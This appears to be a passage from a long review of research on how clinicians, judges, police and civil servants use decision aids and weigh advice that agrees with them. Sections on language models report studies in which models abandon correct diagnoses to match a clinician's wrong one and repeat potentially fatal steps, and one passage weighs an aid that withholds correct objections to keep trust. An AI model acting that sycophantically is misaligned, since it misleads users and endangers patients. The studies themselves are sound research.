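The best argument for an aid that resembles its user is that the user may listen when it disagrees. The kidney experiment supports this for values, and *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) supports it for mistakes. In its experiments, with 901 people on three tasks, some aids tended to make the mistakes that people make, while others made mistakes at random or mostly where people tend to be right. Participants took opposing advice more readily from aids whose mistakes were more like people's. A person who sees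 an aid fail on an easy case may reasonably doubt its other advice.

But the similar aids disagreed with people less often, so this advantage applied less often. The dissimilar aids influenced people's decisions more overall and raised their accuracy slightly more.

The earlier example of overlapping errors shows how this can happen. The similar aid contradicted the doctor in 10 of 100 cases and the independent one in 32. If she gives way to the similar aid half the time and to the independent one a quarter of the time, the similar aid changes 5 of her decisions and the independent one changes 8. To change as many decisions as the independent aid, the similar one would have to persuade her at more than three times the rate when it objected.

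More influence helps only if it leads people to better decisions. When an aid's values differ from its user's, as in the kidney experiment, its influence may simply replace the user's priorities with someone else's. The two studies are therefore consistent with the earlier argument for an aid that has the doctor's values but makes its own estimates of the facts. Neither study tested this combination, because each varied only one kind of similarity.

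Resemblance can also improve decisions directly when the user's own preferences determine the right answer. Solomon describes experiments in which Aksoy and colleagues found that people made better decisions with a recommender whose logic resembled their own strategy. Participants could see the recommender's formula, a weighted sum of four scores, so they could probably tell how well it matched their strategy. That would be much harder with a language model or a complex medical aid.

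### Agreement as a way to earn trust

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turn the case for resemblance into a mathematical model. It divides decisions into those where the human is confident and those where the human is uncertain. In confident cases, the human always keeps their own judgement. In uncertain cases, they follow the aid with a probability that depends on how often it has agreed with them when they were confident:

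probability of following the aid = 1 − share of confident cases in which it disagrees

The error rate in uncertain cases is then a weighted average of the aid's error rate and the human's:

team error = (probability of following × aid's error) + (probability of not following × human's error)

Suppose a doctor is wrong in 40% of the cases she is uncertain about, and the aid is wrong in 20% of them. If the aid disagrees with her in 10% of the cases she is confident about, she follows it in 90% of the uncertain ones, and the team's error rate there is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%. If the aid disagrees with her in half of the confident cases, she follows it in only half of the uncertain ones, and the error rate rises to 30%. The aid's advice in uncertain cases is equally good in both examples, but she follows it less often in the second.

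The same formula sets a limit on how much accuracy is worth giving up for agreement. Cutting disagreement from 50% to 10% helps only if the aid's error rate in uncertain cases stays below about 29%. Above that, the doctor follows the aid more often but does worse than with the aid she trusted less. She would fully trust an aid that copied her judgement in every case, but her error rate would stay at 40%.

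Amin and colleagues call this a trade-off between alignment and complementarity. Alignment here means agreeing with the human's confident judgements, which is broader than matching their values. Complementarity means being right where the human tends to be wrong. They prove, for a simple class of models, that one aid generally cannot be the best at both. When the two goals conflict, the closer the aid is to the best possible agreement, the more accuracy it can lose in uncertain cases with each further gain in agreement.

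Their solution is to train two models, one for each goal, and switch between them. Ideally, the choice of model would depend on whether the user felt confident. The system usually can't measure that, so it shows the advice of whichever model has higher confidence in its answer.

The researchers tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. The table gives the accuracy of each aid and of a simulated person who used it. Without an aid, the simulated person was right 65.1% of the time.

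| Type of aid | Aid alone | Simulated person with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on all the pictures | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned, trained to match people's confident answers | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary, trained for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single aid trained for the best team result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between the aligned and complementary aids | 82.6% | 75.1% |

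The aligned and complementary aids were about equally accurate on their own, but the simulated person did 9 percentage points better with the complementary one. With the aligned aid, the person did worse than with no aid. The person came to trust it because it agreed with them about the objects, but its advice about the dogs was poor.

Switching between the two produced the best team, but these figures are weak evidence about real users. Amin and colleagues collected real people's answers for 500 pictures and used them to simulate human judgements and confidence. They also simulated, rather than observed, people's decisions about whether to take the aid's advice. They used their own formula, in which agreement produces trust, so the results show what would happen if people behaved as the formula assumes. The researchers stopped training the individual models early, at about human accuracy,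 so that a person could still contribute. Even so, the switching aid was more accurate alone than with the simulated person, who sometimes ignored it.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that confident people never change their minds. If that were true, objecting to a confident doctor could only reduce her trust in the aid, and the aid would do best to agree with her even when she was wrong. But confident mistakes can be common, as the doctors' pneumonia estimates at the walk-in clinic showed.

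Under the formula, an aid also loses trust when it correctly disagrees with the user. If a doctor is right in 90% of the cases where she is confident, a perfect aid will disagree with her in the other 10%, and she will follow it less as a result. An aid that agreed with her in all the cases where she was confident would keep her full trust.

Extending the example slightly shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the doctor sees 100 patients. She is confident about 60 and misjudges 6 of them. She is uncertain about the other 40, and both aids err in 20% of those cases. One aid always agrees with her when she is confident, so she makes those 6 mistakes and another 8 in the uncertain cases, 14 in total. The other aid correctly objects to all 6 confident mistakes, but she trusts it slightly less, so she makes 8.8 mistakes on average in the uncertain cases. If she rejects all 6 objections,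 her total is 14.8, and the agreeable aid is slightly better. If she accepts even one, her total falls to 13.8, and the aid that objects is better.

Before building an aid that withholds correct objections, designers would therefore need to know how often confident people accept them. In this example, the agreeable aid is better only if the doctor accepts fewer than about one in seven correct objections. The case for the agreeable aid would be stronger if the other aid also made many mistaken objections, because those would reduce trust in it without correcting anything.

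This kind of aid also creates a problem of honesty. When the switching system shows its aligned model's answer, it is predicting what people would say, but the doctor would probably take its agreement as a second opinion. If she knew how the system worked, she would have good reason to ignore its agreement when she was confident, and it is unclear whether that agreement would still lead her to trust the system when she was uncertain.

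## What clinicians do with advice that agrees with them

Clinicians have more relevant training than the volunteers in most experiments on reliance, and they have a professional duty to question advice whether or not it agrees with them. Several experiments have tested whether they do, and others have tested whether they follow bad advice they could have caught. When the advice comes from a language model, a doctor can also change it by mentioning her own opinion.

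### Triage advice in mental health

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals, along with psychology students who knew how to assess and triage patients. Participants judged a written case and saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted their diagnosis.

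Some of this scepticism may be reasonable. Suppose a psychologist is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and an aid is right in 80%, with independent errors. The aid will be right in 97% of the cases where they agree but only 31% of those where they disagree. She should therefore trust the aid more when it agrees with her than when it disagrees, and this gap widens as her own accuracy rises.

But participants rated their own expertise, and people who claim to be experts may not be more accurate. And the main outcome was how likely participants said they were to accept the advice, so the study doesn't show whether their preference for agreement led to worse decisions.

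### Pathologists and tumour cells

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used a task with a known answer, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Pathologists often make this estimate because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

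Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with at least 15 years' experience, estimated this percentage for 20 images. They saw the same images again at least two weeks later, this time with a real AI model's predictions, which were very accurate for about half of them. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

To study what happened when the AI repeated a pathologist's mistake, the researchers analysed only final estimates that were more than five percentage points from the truth. They first compared the gap between the AI's prediction and the pathologist's earlier estimate with the gap between the AI's prediction and the final estimate. For every extra 10 points in the first gap, the second was about 6 points larger.

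Pathologists who gave the AI's estimate equal weight every time would still end up closer to it when it was nearer their own. Ending up closer therefore doesn't show that they listened to the AI more when it agreed with them. Suppose a pathologist always moves 40% of the way from her first estimate to the AI's. If her first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, she ends at 48%, 12 points from the AI. If the AI's estimate is 50%, she ends at 44%, only 6 points away. Rosbach and colleagues call this steady attachment to a first estimate commitment bias.

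To separate this effect from confirmation bias, the researchers estimated how much weight the pathologists gave to the AI's number and to the earlier estimate, both when the two were within 15 points of each other and when they were further apart.

| AI's prediction | Weight on the pathologist's earlier estimate | Weight on the AI | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
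| More than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

If the pathologists showed only commitment bias, the weights in the two rows should be about the same. Instead, the AI's advice had more influence when it was close to the pathologist's own view, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. When two numbers are always within 15 points of each other, they rise and fall together, so it is hard to separate their effects on the final answer with a regression. The researchers also required the AI and both of the pathologist's estimates to be wrong in the same direction in the close cases, but not in the distant ones. On a simpler measure of how far people moved towards the AI, which runs from 0 to 1, the difference was small, at 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice.

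The confidence ratings are more worrying. Pathologists felt surer of their answers in the close cases, although all of those answers were wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that it had the opposite effect. With the countdown, the slope linking the two gaps fell from 0.65 to 0.56. But this slope cannot distinguish the two biases, because it would fall by the same amount if hurried pathologists moved 44% of the way towards the AI in every case instead of 35%. A separate measure confirmed that they relied on the AI more when hurried. The researchers did not repeat the comparison of weights with and without the countdown, so we don't know whether the pathologists also became less inclined to favour advice that agreed with them.

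The increase in reliance fits an earlier experiment cited in *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis. In that experiment, people given 25 seconds per decision disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than people given 10.

### Mistakes that agreement leaves in place

Rosenbacke's *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) calls it "false confirmation" when an AI agrees with a clinician who is wrong. Eleven physicians made 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's advice, and then with an explanation of the advice. False confirmation accounted for over two-thirds of their errors. Rosbach and colleagues report that almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed.

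The physicians had already made these errors, so the AI did not cause them. But it failed to correct them, and its agreement may have discouraged anyone from looking further.

Kempt and Nagel propose letting an AI provide the second opinion on a diagnosis unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand would consult a second human even when the AI agrees. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and XAI second opinion* that the choice between these approaches depends on how often the AI confirms a wrong diagnosis and how much harm that does.

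Kempt and Nagel's rule would work particularly badly with an aid that had copied its user's errors. In the earlier example of overlapping errors, 4 of the doctor's mistakes would go unreviewed with an independent aid, compared with 15 with an aid that shared most of her errors. The hospital would seek fewer second opinions, but only because the aid missed more of the cases that needed one.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

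A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model. It recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using such models and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

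Physicians who received the flawed set of advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so if the sound advice helped both groups equally, the errors lowered reasoning scores in the affected cases by about 28 points.

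The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI. Because the Pakistani trial compared groups, it also can't show how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis and how many had never reached one.

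*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known older result, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. A real product might have a smaller effect, because the researchers invented the suggestions and used the first ten to build the readers' trust.

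Clinicians may follow advice even when they doubt it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians reviewed 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They rejected 16% of the correct ones. After each case they learned whether the AI had been right, but their trust declined only slightly over the session.

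Wrong advice can also become a belief that a doctor later tries to confirm. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly labelled some fictional patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave these patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although it worked no better for them than for other patients. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the treatment had no effect on anyone. Most physicians did not correct their view, even though they had seen evidence against the AI's label. Automation bias seems to have led them to accept the label, and confirmation bias to keep believing it.

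Results from a real-world trial are more hopeful. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared clinical notes written by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this test could easily miss a few cases in which a physician copied a serious mistake.

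### What decides which bias appears

Clinicians can show confirmation bias only if they already have a view to confirm. Rosbach and Rosenbacke both collected the clinician's own judgement before showing the AI's, while Choudhury and colleagues presented each case and its recommendation together. The design of a study therefore partly determines which bias it can detect. More direct tests come from trials that vary whether doctors give their judgement before or after seeing the AI's.

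Clinicians can change their answer after seeing an AI's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When it differed from theirs, they accepted it 79% of the time. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct answer, so its advice is unlikely to explain the change. The aid could help these clinicians a lot because they had made many mistakes and the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them.

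Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice, but not reliably. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, ten of which examined how expertise affected clinicians' decisions with an AI. In five, experts followed the AI's recommendations less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found experts less likely to follow incorrect advice. However, Rosenbacke reanalysed the decisions of 109 clinicians diagnosing melanoma and found that they abandoned correct diagnoses after wrong advice often enough to cancel most of the AI's benefit. The problem was worse among the most experienced.

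Experts can also be too sceptical. In the ear study, otology professors accepted contradictory advice 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents. But when the professors rejected that advice, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

Jackson and colleagues report that clinicians with more self-confidence were less susceptible to incorrect advice, but confidence can also make people dismiss good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), endoscopists looking for disease in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of decisions. When the researchers removed the AI's markings, the endoscopists became less confident but no less accurate, so confidence is a poor guide to whether a clinician needs help.

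The evidence on difficulty is less clear. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is hard to check. But in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted recommendations less on cases they found difficult. Both findings can be true, because a nurse who can't work out the answer may distrust the aid but follow it anyway for lack of a better option.

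These findings suggest that doctors are most likely to defer when they are unsure and the aid seems competent, and most likely to insist on their own view when they feel like experts. The same doctor could do both in one shift. An aid fitted to her values would leave both tendencies in place, but she would have fewer chances to notice them because it would agree with her more often.

### When the model adopts the doctor's mistake

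Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a language model may give a different answer depending on what the doctor thinks, particularly if she includes her own diagnosis in the question.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 customised to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. Physicians did better with it than they had with conventional resources, but the transcripts suggested that the model was drawing on their answers despite its instructions.

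In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) later analysed data from that trial using GPT-4o. The model listed at least three of the same possible diagnoses as the physician in 8% of simulations when it worked alone, and in 79% after it saw the physician's list. A physician who thought the two lists were independent would find this agreement very convincing.

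In their main experiment, the researchers tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses on its own. It then tried again after seeing notes from either an expert, whose list contained the right diagnosis, or a less able clinician, whose list did not. In both conditions, the researchers instructed it to do its own analysis.

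The expert's notes made the models 20 percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis, though some of that gain could have come from copying it from the notes. The misleading notes made them 5 points less likely to include it on average, but the drop was 30 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, which independent clinicians had graded by severity. Across 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while the most careful version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

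Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen correctly. The last column of the table gives the calculated chance that a doctor is right once the model has switched to her diagnosis, assuming she is right in half of these disagreements.

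| Model | Gives way when the doctor is right | Gives way when the doctor is wrong | Chance that the doctor is right if it gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26% | 6% | 81% |

GPT-4o accepted almost every argument, so persuading it is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. Persuading GPT-5 when it is set to reason more is better evidence, but that model also rejected about three-quarters of correct arguments. A doctor who wants an assistant that accepts corrections would need different settings from one who wants an independent check.

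Whether a clinician explains a wrong diagnosis can also affect how often a model defers to it. GPT-5 without reasoning deferred more often when the clinician explained the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deferred less often, 43% of the time with an explanation compared with 74% without one. The researchers suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons more critically and treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but they did not test this.

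All of these models have newer successors, and the most compliant ones are the oldest. But Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, found a similar weakness in models current in March 2026, including ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave five models 200 diagnostic cases in Turkish. Without a hint, the models were right in 54% to 65% of cases. When they added to the question that a specialist had already made a particular wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to between 29% and 44%. The models' stated confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

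The researchers had not turned on the models' extended reasoning, which might have reduced the effect. Giving weight to a specialist's opinion is also sensible, since specialists are usually right, and a model that does so might be more accurate on average in ordinary practice. But if the specialist is the one asking, she gets her own opinion back and may treat it as independent support.

### Making models harder to sway

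In their experiments, Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the clinician's notes that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". Misleading notes had lowered the performance of GPT-5 without reasoning by 10 percentage points, and the statement removed this loss without reducing the benefit of expert notes. Telling the model that its user was an inexperienced clinician had a similar effect. Neither method reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

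A doctor who is confidently wrong is unlikely to write such a sentence, so the software might have to add it for her, which would misdescribe her to the model. It is simpler to ask for the model's diagnosis before entering one's own, as Lopez and colleagues also recommend.

Another safeguard is to run the same case many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. With this filter, the models repeated an average of 5% of potentially fatal recommendations, down from 32%, and kept 73% of the helpful ones. It works because models often copied a harmful step in some runs but not others. It was much less effective for GPT-4o, which copied many harmful steps consistently.

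Lopez and colleagues partly blame the problem on training suited to consumer chatbots. They want health systems to be able to train models to form their own hypotheses, but they did not test such training. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which studies how models respond to patients' mistaken beliefs, cites research showing that models trained to be warmer endorse false beliefs more often. In one of its own examples, a model deferred to a patient's belief in a nonexistent disease and replaced a correct diagnosis with it.

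This could also affect fitted aids. A language model given a doctor's standing instructions and past decisions has a lot of information about what she is likely to think, even if she doesn't state a diagnosis. None of these experiments tested whether that information is enough to sway the model's advice.

### Looking things up and confirming

The risk of confirming doctors' biases is greater if they consult language models mainly to check that their own judgment is right. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with AI tools and interviewed them about it. Left to themselves, the clinicians used simple prompts to look up facts or confirm what they thought. They often skimmed the answer, found one detail that supported their view and moved on.

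Clinicians engaged more critically when the researchers changed the set-up. In one version, the model acted as a specialist, and the clinician had to send it a formal referral note. Diagrams of the model's reasoning also helped, because clinicians could quickly compare and criticise its parts.

The clinicians disliked answers expressed as probabilities. This is a difficulty for the design Creel and her co-authors prefer, which shows a probability instead of a recommendation.

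In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians thought aloud while using AI information to plan a patient's care. Confirmation was also the most common form of agreement in this study. One clinician said that learning what most other clinicians had done gave "a little reassurance" about a decision not to give fluids. In many other cases, clinicians agreed with the AI but said it had not influenced them. These reports may be wrong, because people often misjudge what has influenced them.

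Both studies were small and qualitative, so they can't show how common these habits are. Checking a decision is a good use of an aid if the aid can reveal a mistake. The problem arises when a clinician who is looking for support uses a model that bases its answer on her own values.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments let clinicians adjust an aid to their own values and then measured their errors in patient care. Jackson and colleagues found that the commonly studied factors were expertise, explanations, the correctness of the AI's advice and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI. Solomon let people configure an aid, but in experiments about baseball and exercise.

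Most of the research also concerns decisions in which the user's values matter little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, including 88 about interpreting diagnostic information and 26 about choosing or planning treatment. Whether to treat a patient with a 15% risk depends on the clinician's values, unlike the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. Only four of the 26 treatment studies measured effectiveness by what happened to patients. In Jackson and colleagues' review, just two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

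A useful trial could give all its doctors the same risk estimates, some of them wrong. It could randomly assign each doctor an aid with a standard threshold, an aid with a threshold she had chosen, or an aid that had learned from her past decisions. Researchers could then compare how often doctors in each group noticed the wrong estimates. They would also have to measure each doctor's values separately from her decisions.

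## What officials do with advice that agrees with them

Judges, police officers and civil servants often learn less about their mistakes than clinicians do. A judge who sets bail, the money a defendant must pay to stay out of jail before trial, will probably hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but nobody will ever know if someone she jails would have caused no trouble. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that this imbalance may push officials towards harsh decisions. A new policy can take years to show results, and even then people may disagree about whether it succeeded.

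The law also settles some trade-offs for officials that a doctor and patient could settle for themselves. US bail judges, for instance, may consider only those characteristics of a defendant that bear on the risk of misconduct before trial. An aid fitted to one judge's priorities might therefore apply preferences that she has no right to apply.

Officials must defend their decisions to the public, so they can use advice to justify a decision they have already made. An aid that agrees with an official is useful to her for this purpose even if she learns nothing from it.

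### Teacher scores and stereotypes

Selective adherence is following an algorithm's advice mainly when it matches one's prior views or stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. All were told that the scores were 95% accurate, but some were told that they came from an algorithm and others that they came from consultants.

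The first experiment tested automation bias in 605 citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards without special qualifications. Only 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did so when it came from consultants. A repeat with 904 citizens gave similar results, 10.8% and 9.5%. Participants therefore rarely deferred to either source, and no more to the algorithm than to the human experts. If they believed the 95% figure, they may even have given the scores too little weight.

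The repeat also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. The researchers later ran the same test on 1,345 civil servants. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
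|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Overall, citizens dismissed the teacher 12.3% of the time if she had a Moroccan name and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that citizens followed the scores selectively, whether the scores came from an algorithm or from consultants. But the evidence is weak. The gap is statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction, and nearly all of it comes from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. The difference between the consultant and algorithm groups could be due to chance, so the experiment also doesn't show that algorithms protect against stereotypes.

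Experiments by Green and Chen, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe, provide better evidence about algorithms. Members of the public used a risk score to help predict whether defendants would reoffend. They followed the score more closely when it rated a Black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk.

The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They were less likely to dismiss the teacher if she had a Moroccan name, and less likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this was a reaction to a scandal that had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks earlier. The tax authority had chosen which childcare benefit claims to check more closely using an algorithm that took account of nationality. Officials then wrongly accused thousands of families, many with dual nationality, of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned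 the case in their answers. Those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the consultants' advice.

The civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, particularly since the survey panel had links to the government. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how officials behave when they aren't thinking about discrimination.

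In the scandal itself, officials checked the flagged claims by hand, but this did little to catch the algorithm's mistakes because the officials and the software had the same bias. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

### Police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, tested whether police officers prefer advice that fits their professional judgement. They gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officers had to choose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would normally favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers would expect the suspects to head for the motorway in a fast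 car. A mock AI system recommended either the favoured place or the other one, with or without a brief explanation.

On a seven-point scale, officers' average trust in the expected recommendation was about 5.3, with or without an explanation. Their average trust in the unexpected one was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Matching the officers' judgement had a statistically significant effect on trust, but adding an explanation did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

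Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't trust AI blindly, but even well-explained advice won't overturn their intuitions. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Officers scored even the unexpected advice above the middle of the scale. The researchers also excluded a group that received no recommendation from their analysis, so they didn't measure how often the advice changed an officer's choice.

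The experiment also doesn't show that the officers were biased. The scenarios had no correct answer, and someone who knows how robbers usually escape has good reason to doubt a system that predicts something else. But officers with prejudiced intuitions will probably be slow to trust an unprejudiced system that contradicts them.

Explanations did little to solve this problem in another experiment. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) studied retired police officers and members of the public who used an AI system for predictive policing. Explanations that combined text and visuals made the former officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions.

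### When judges overrule risk scores

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A low enough score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) used court records to compare defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

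The scores influenced judges, but judges still rejected more than half of the recommendations to avoid incarceration. The overall incarceration rate for these offences stayed the same, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less culpable. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It rose by 4 points. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

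A researcher who assumed that judges cared only about reoffending would count this leniency as a mistake. In the earlier example of Dr Lind, a developer made the opposite error by recording a mistaken belief as a value. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overlooked judges' other values and so exaggerated how badly judges predict crime.

Judges also used their discretion in less defensible ways. The scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

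An aid fitted to these judges' past sentences could learn both their leniency towards the young and their leniency towards white defendants. The first is a long-standing legal principle and the second is discrimination, but the sentencing data would not show this difference, so someone would have to decide which habits the aid may copy.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures judges' skill separately from their willingness to take risks. It studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges could override an algorithm's advice. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, it compares the misconduct that followed with what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen which 80 to release. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers a different release rate will do exactly as well as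 the algorithm in this comparison, so if she does worse, the cause is her predictions.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from what similar people did when other judges released them.

In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and in a survey they put greater weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put greater weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges jailed more low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested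 for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

This comparison comes close to testing the design that the economic models supported, an aid that uses its user's values but makes its own estimates of the facts. The algorithm used each judge's release rate but made its own predictions, and nine times out of ten it would have chosen better than the judge did. However, the comparison shows what would happen if the algorithm decided alone, whereas a judge who only received its advice could override it.

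Angelova and colleagues also built a model of each judge that predicted the judge's decisions from the case records. Skilled judges did better than their models, apparently because they noticed useful things that the records left out, while less skilled judges did worse than theirs because the models removed some of their inconsistency. An aid that learned from past decisions might therefore make a poor judge more consistent, but it would miss much of what makes a good judge's decisions better.

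### Recommendations as cover

A change in Kentucky's bail law showed that a recommendation can affect judges even if it gives them no new information. Judges there could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they require no money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how risk was calculated. Bail can keep people in jail before trial if they can't afford it, as it did for a man McKay describes, who spent 83 days there after a Kentucky judge set his bail at $7,500 in 2018.

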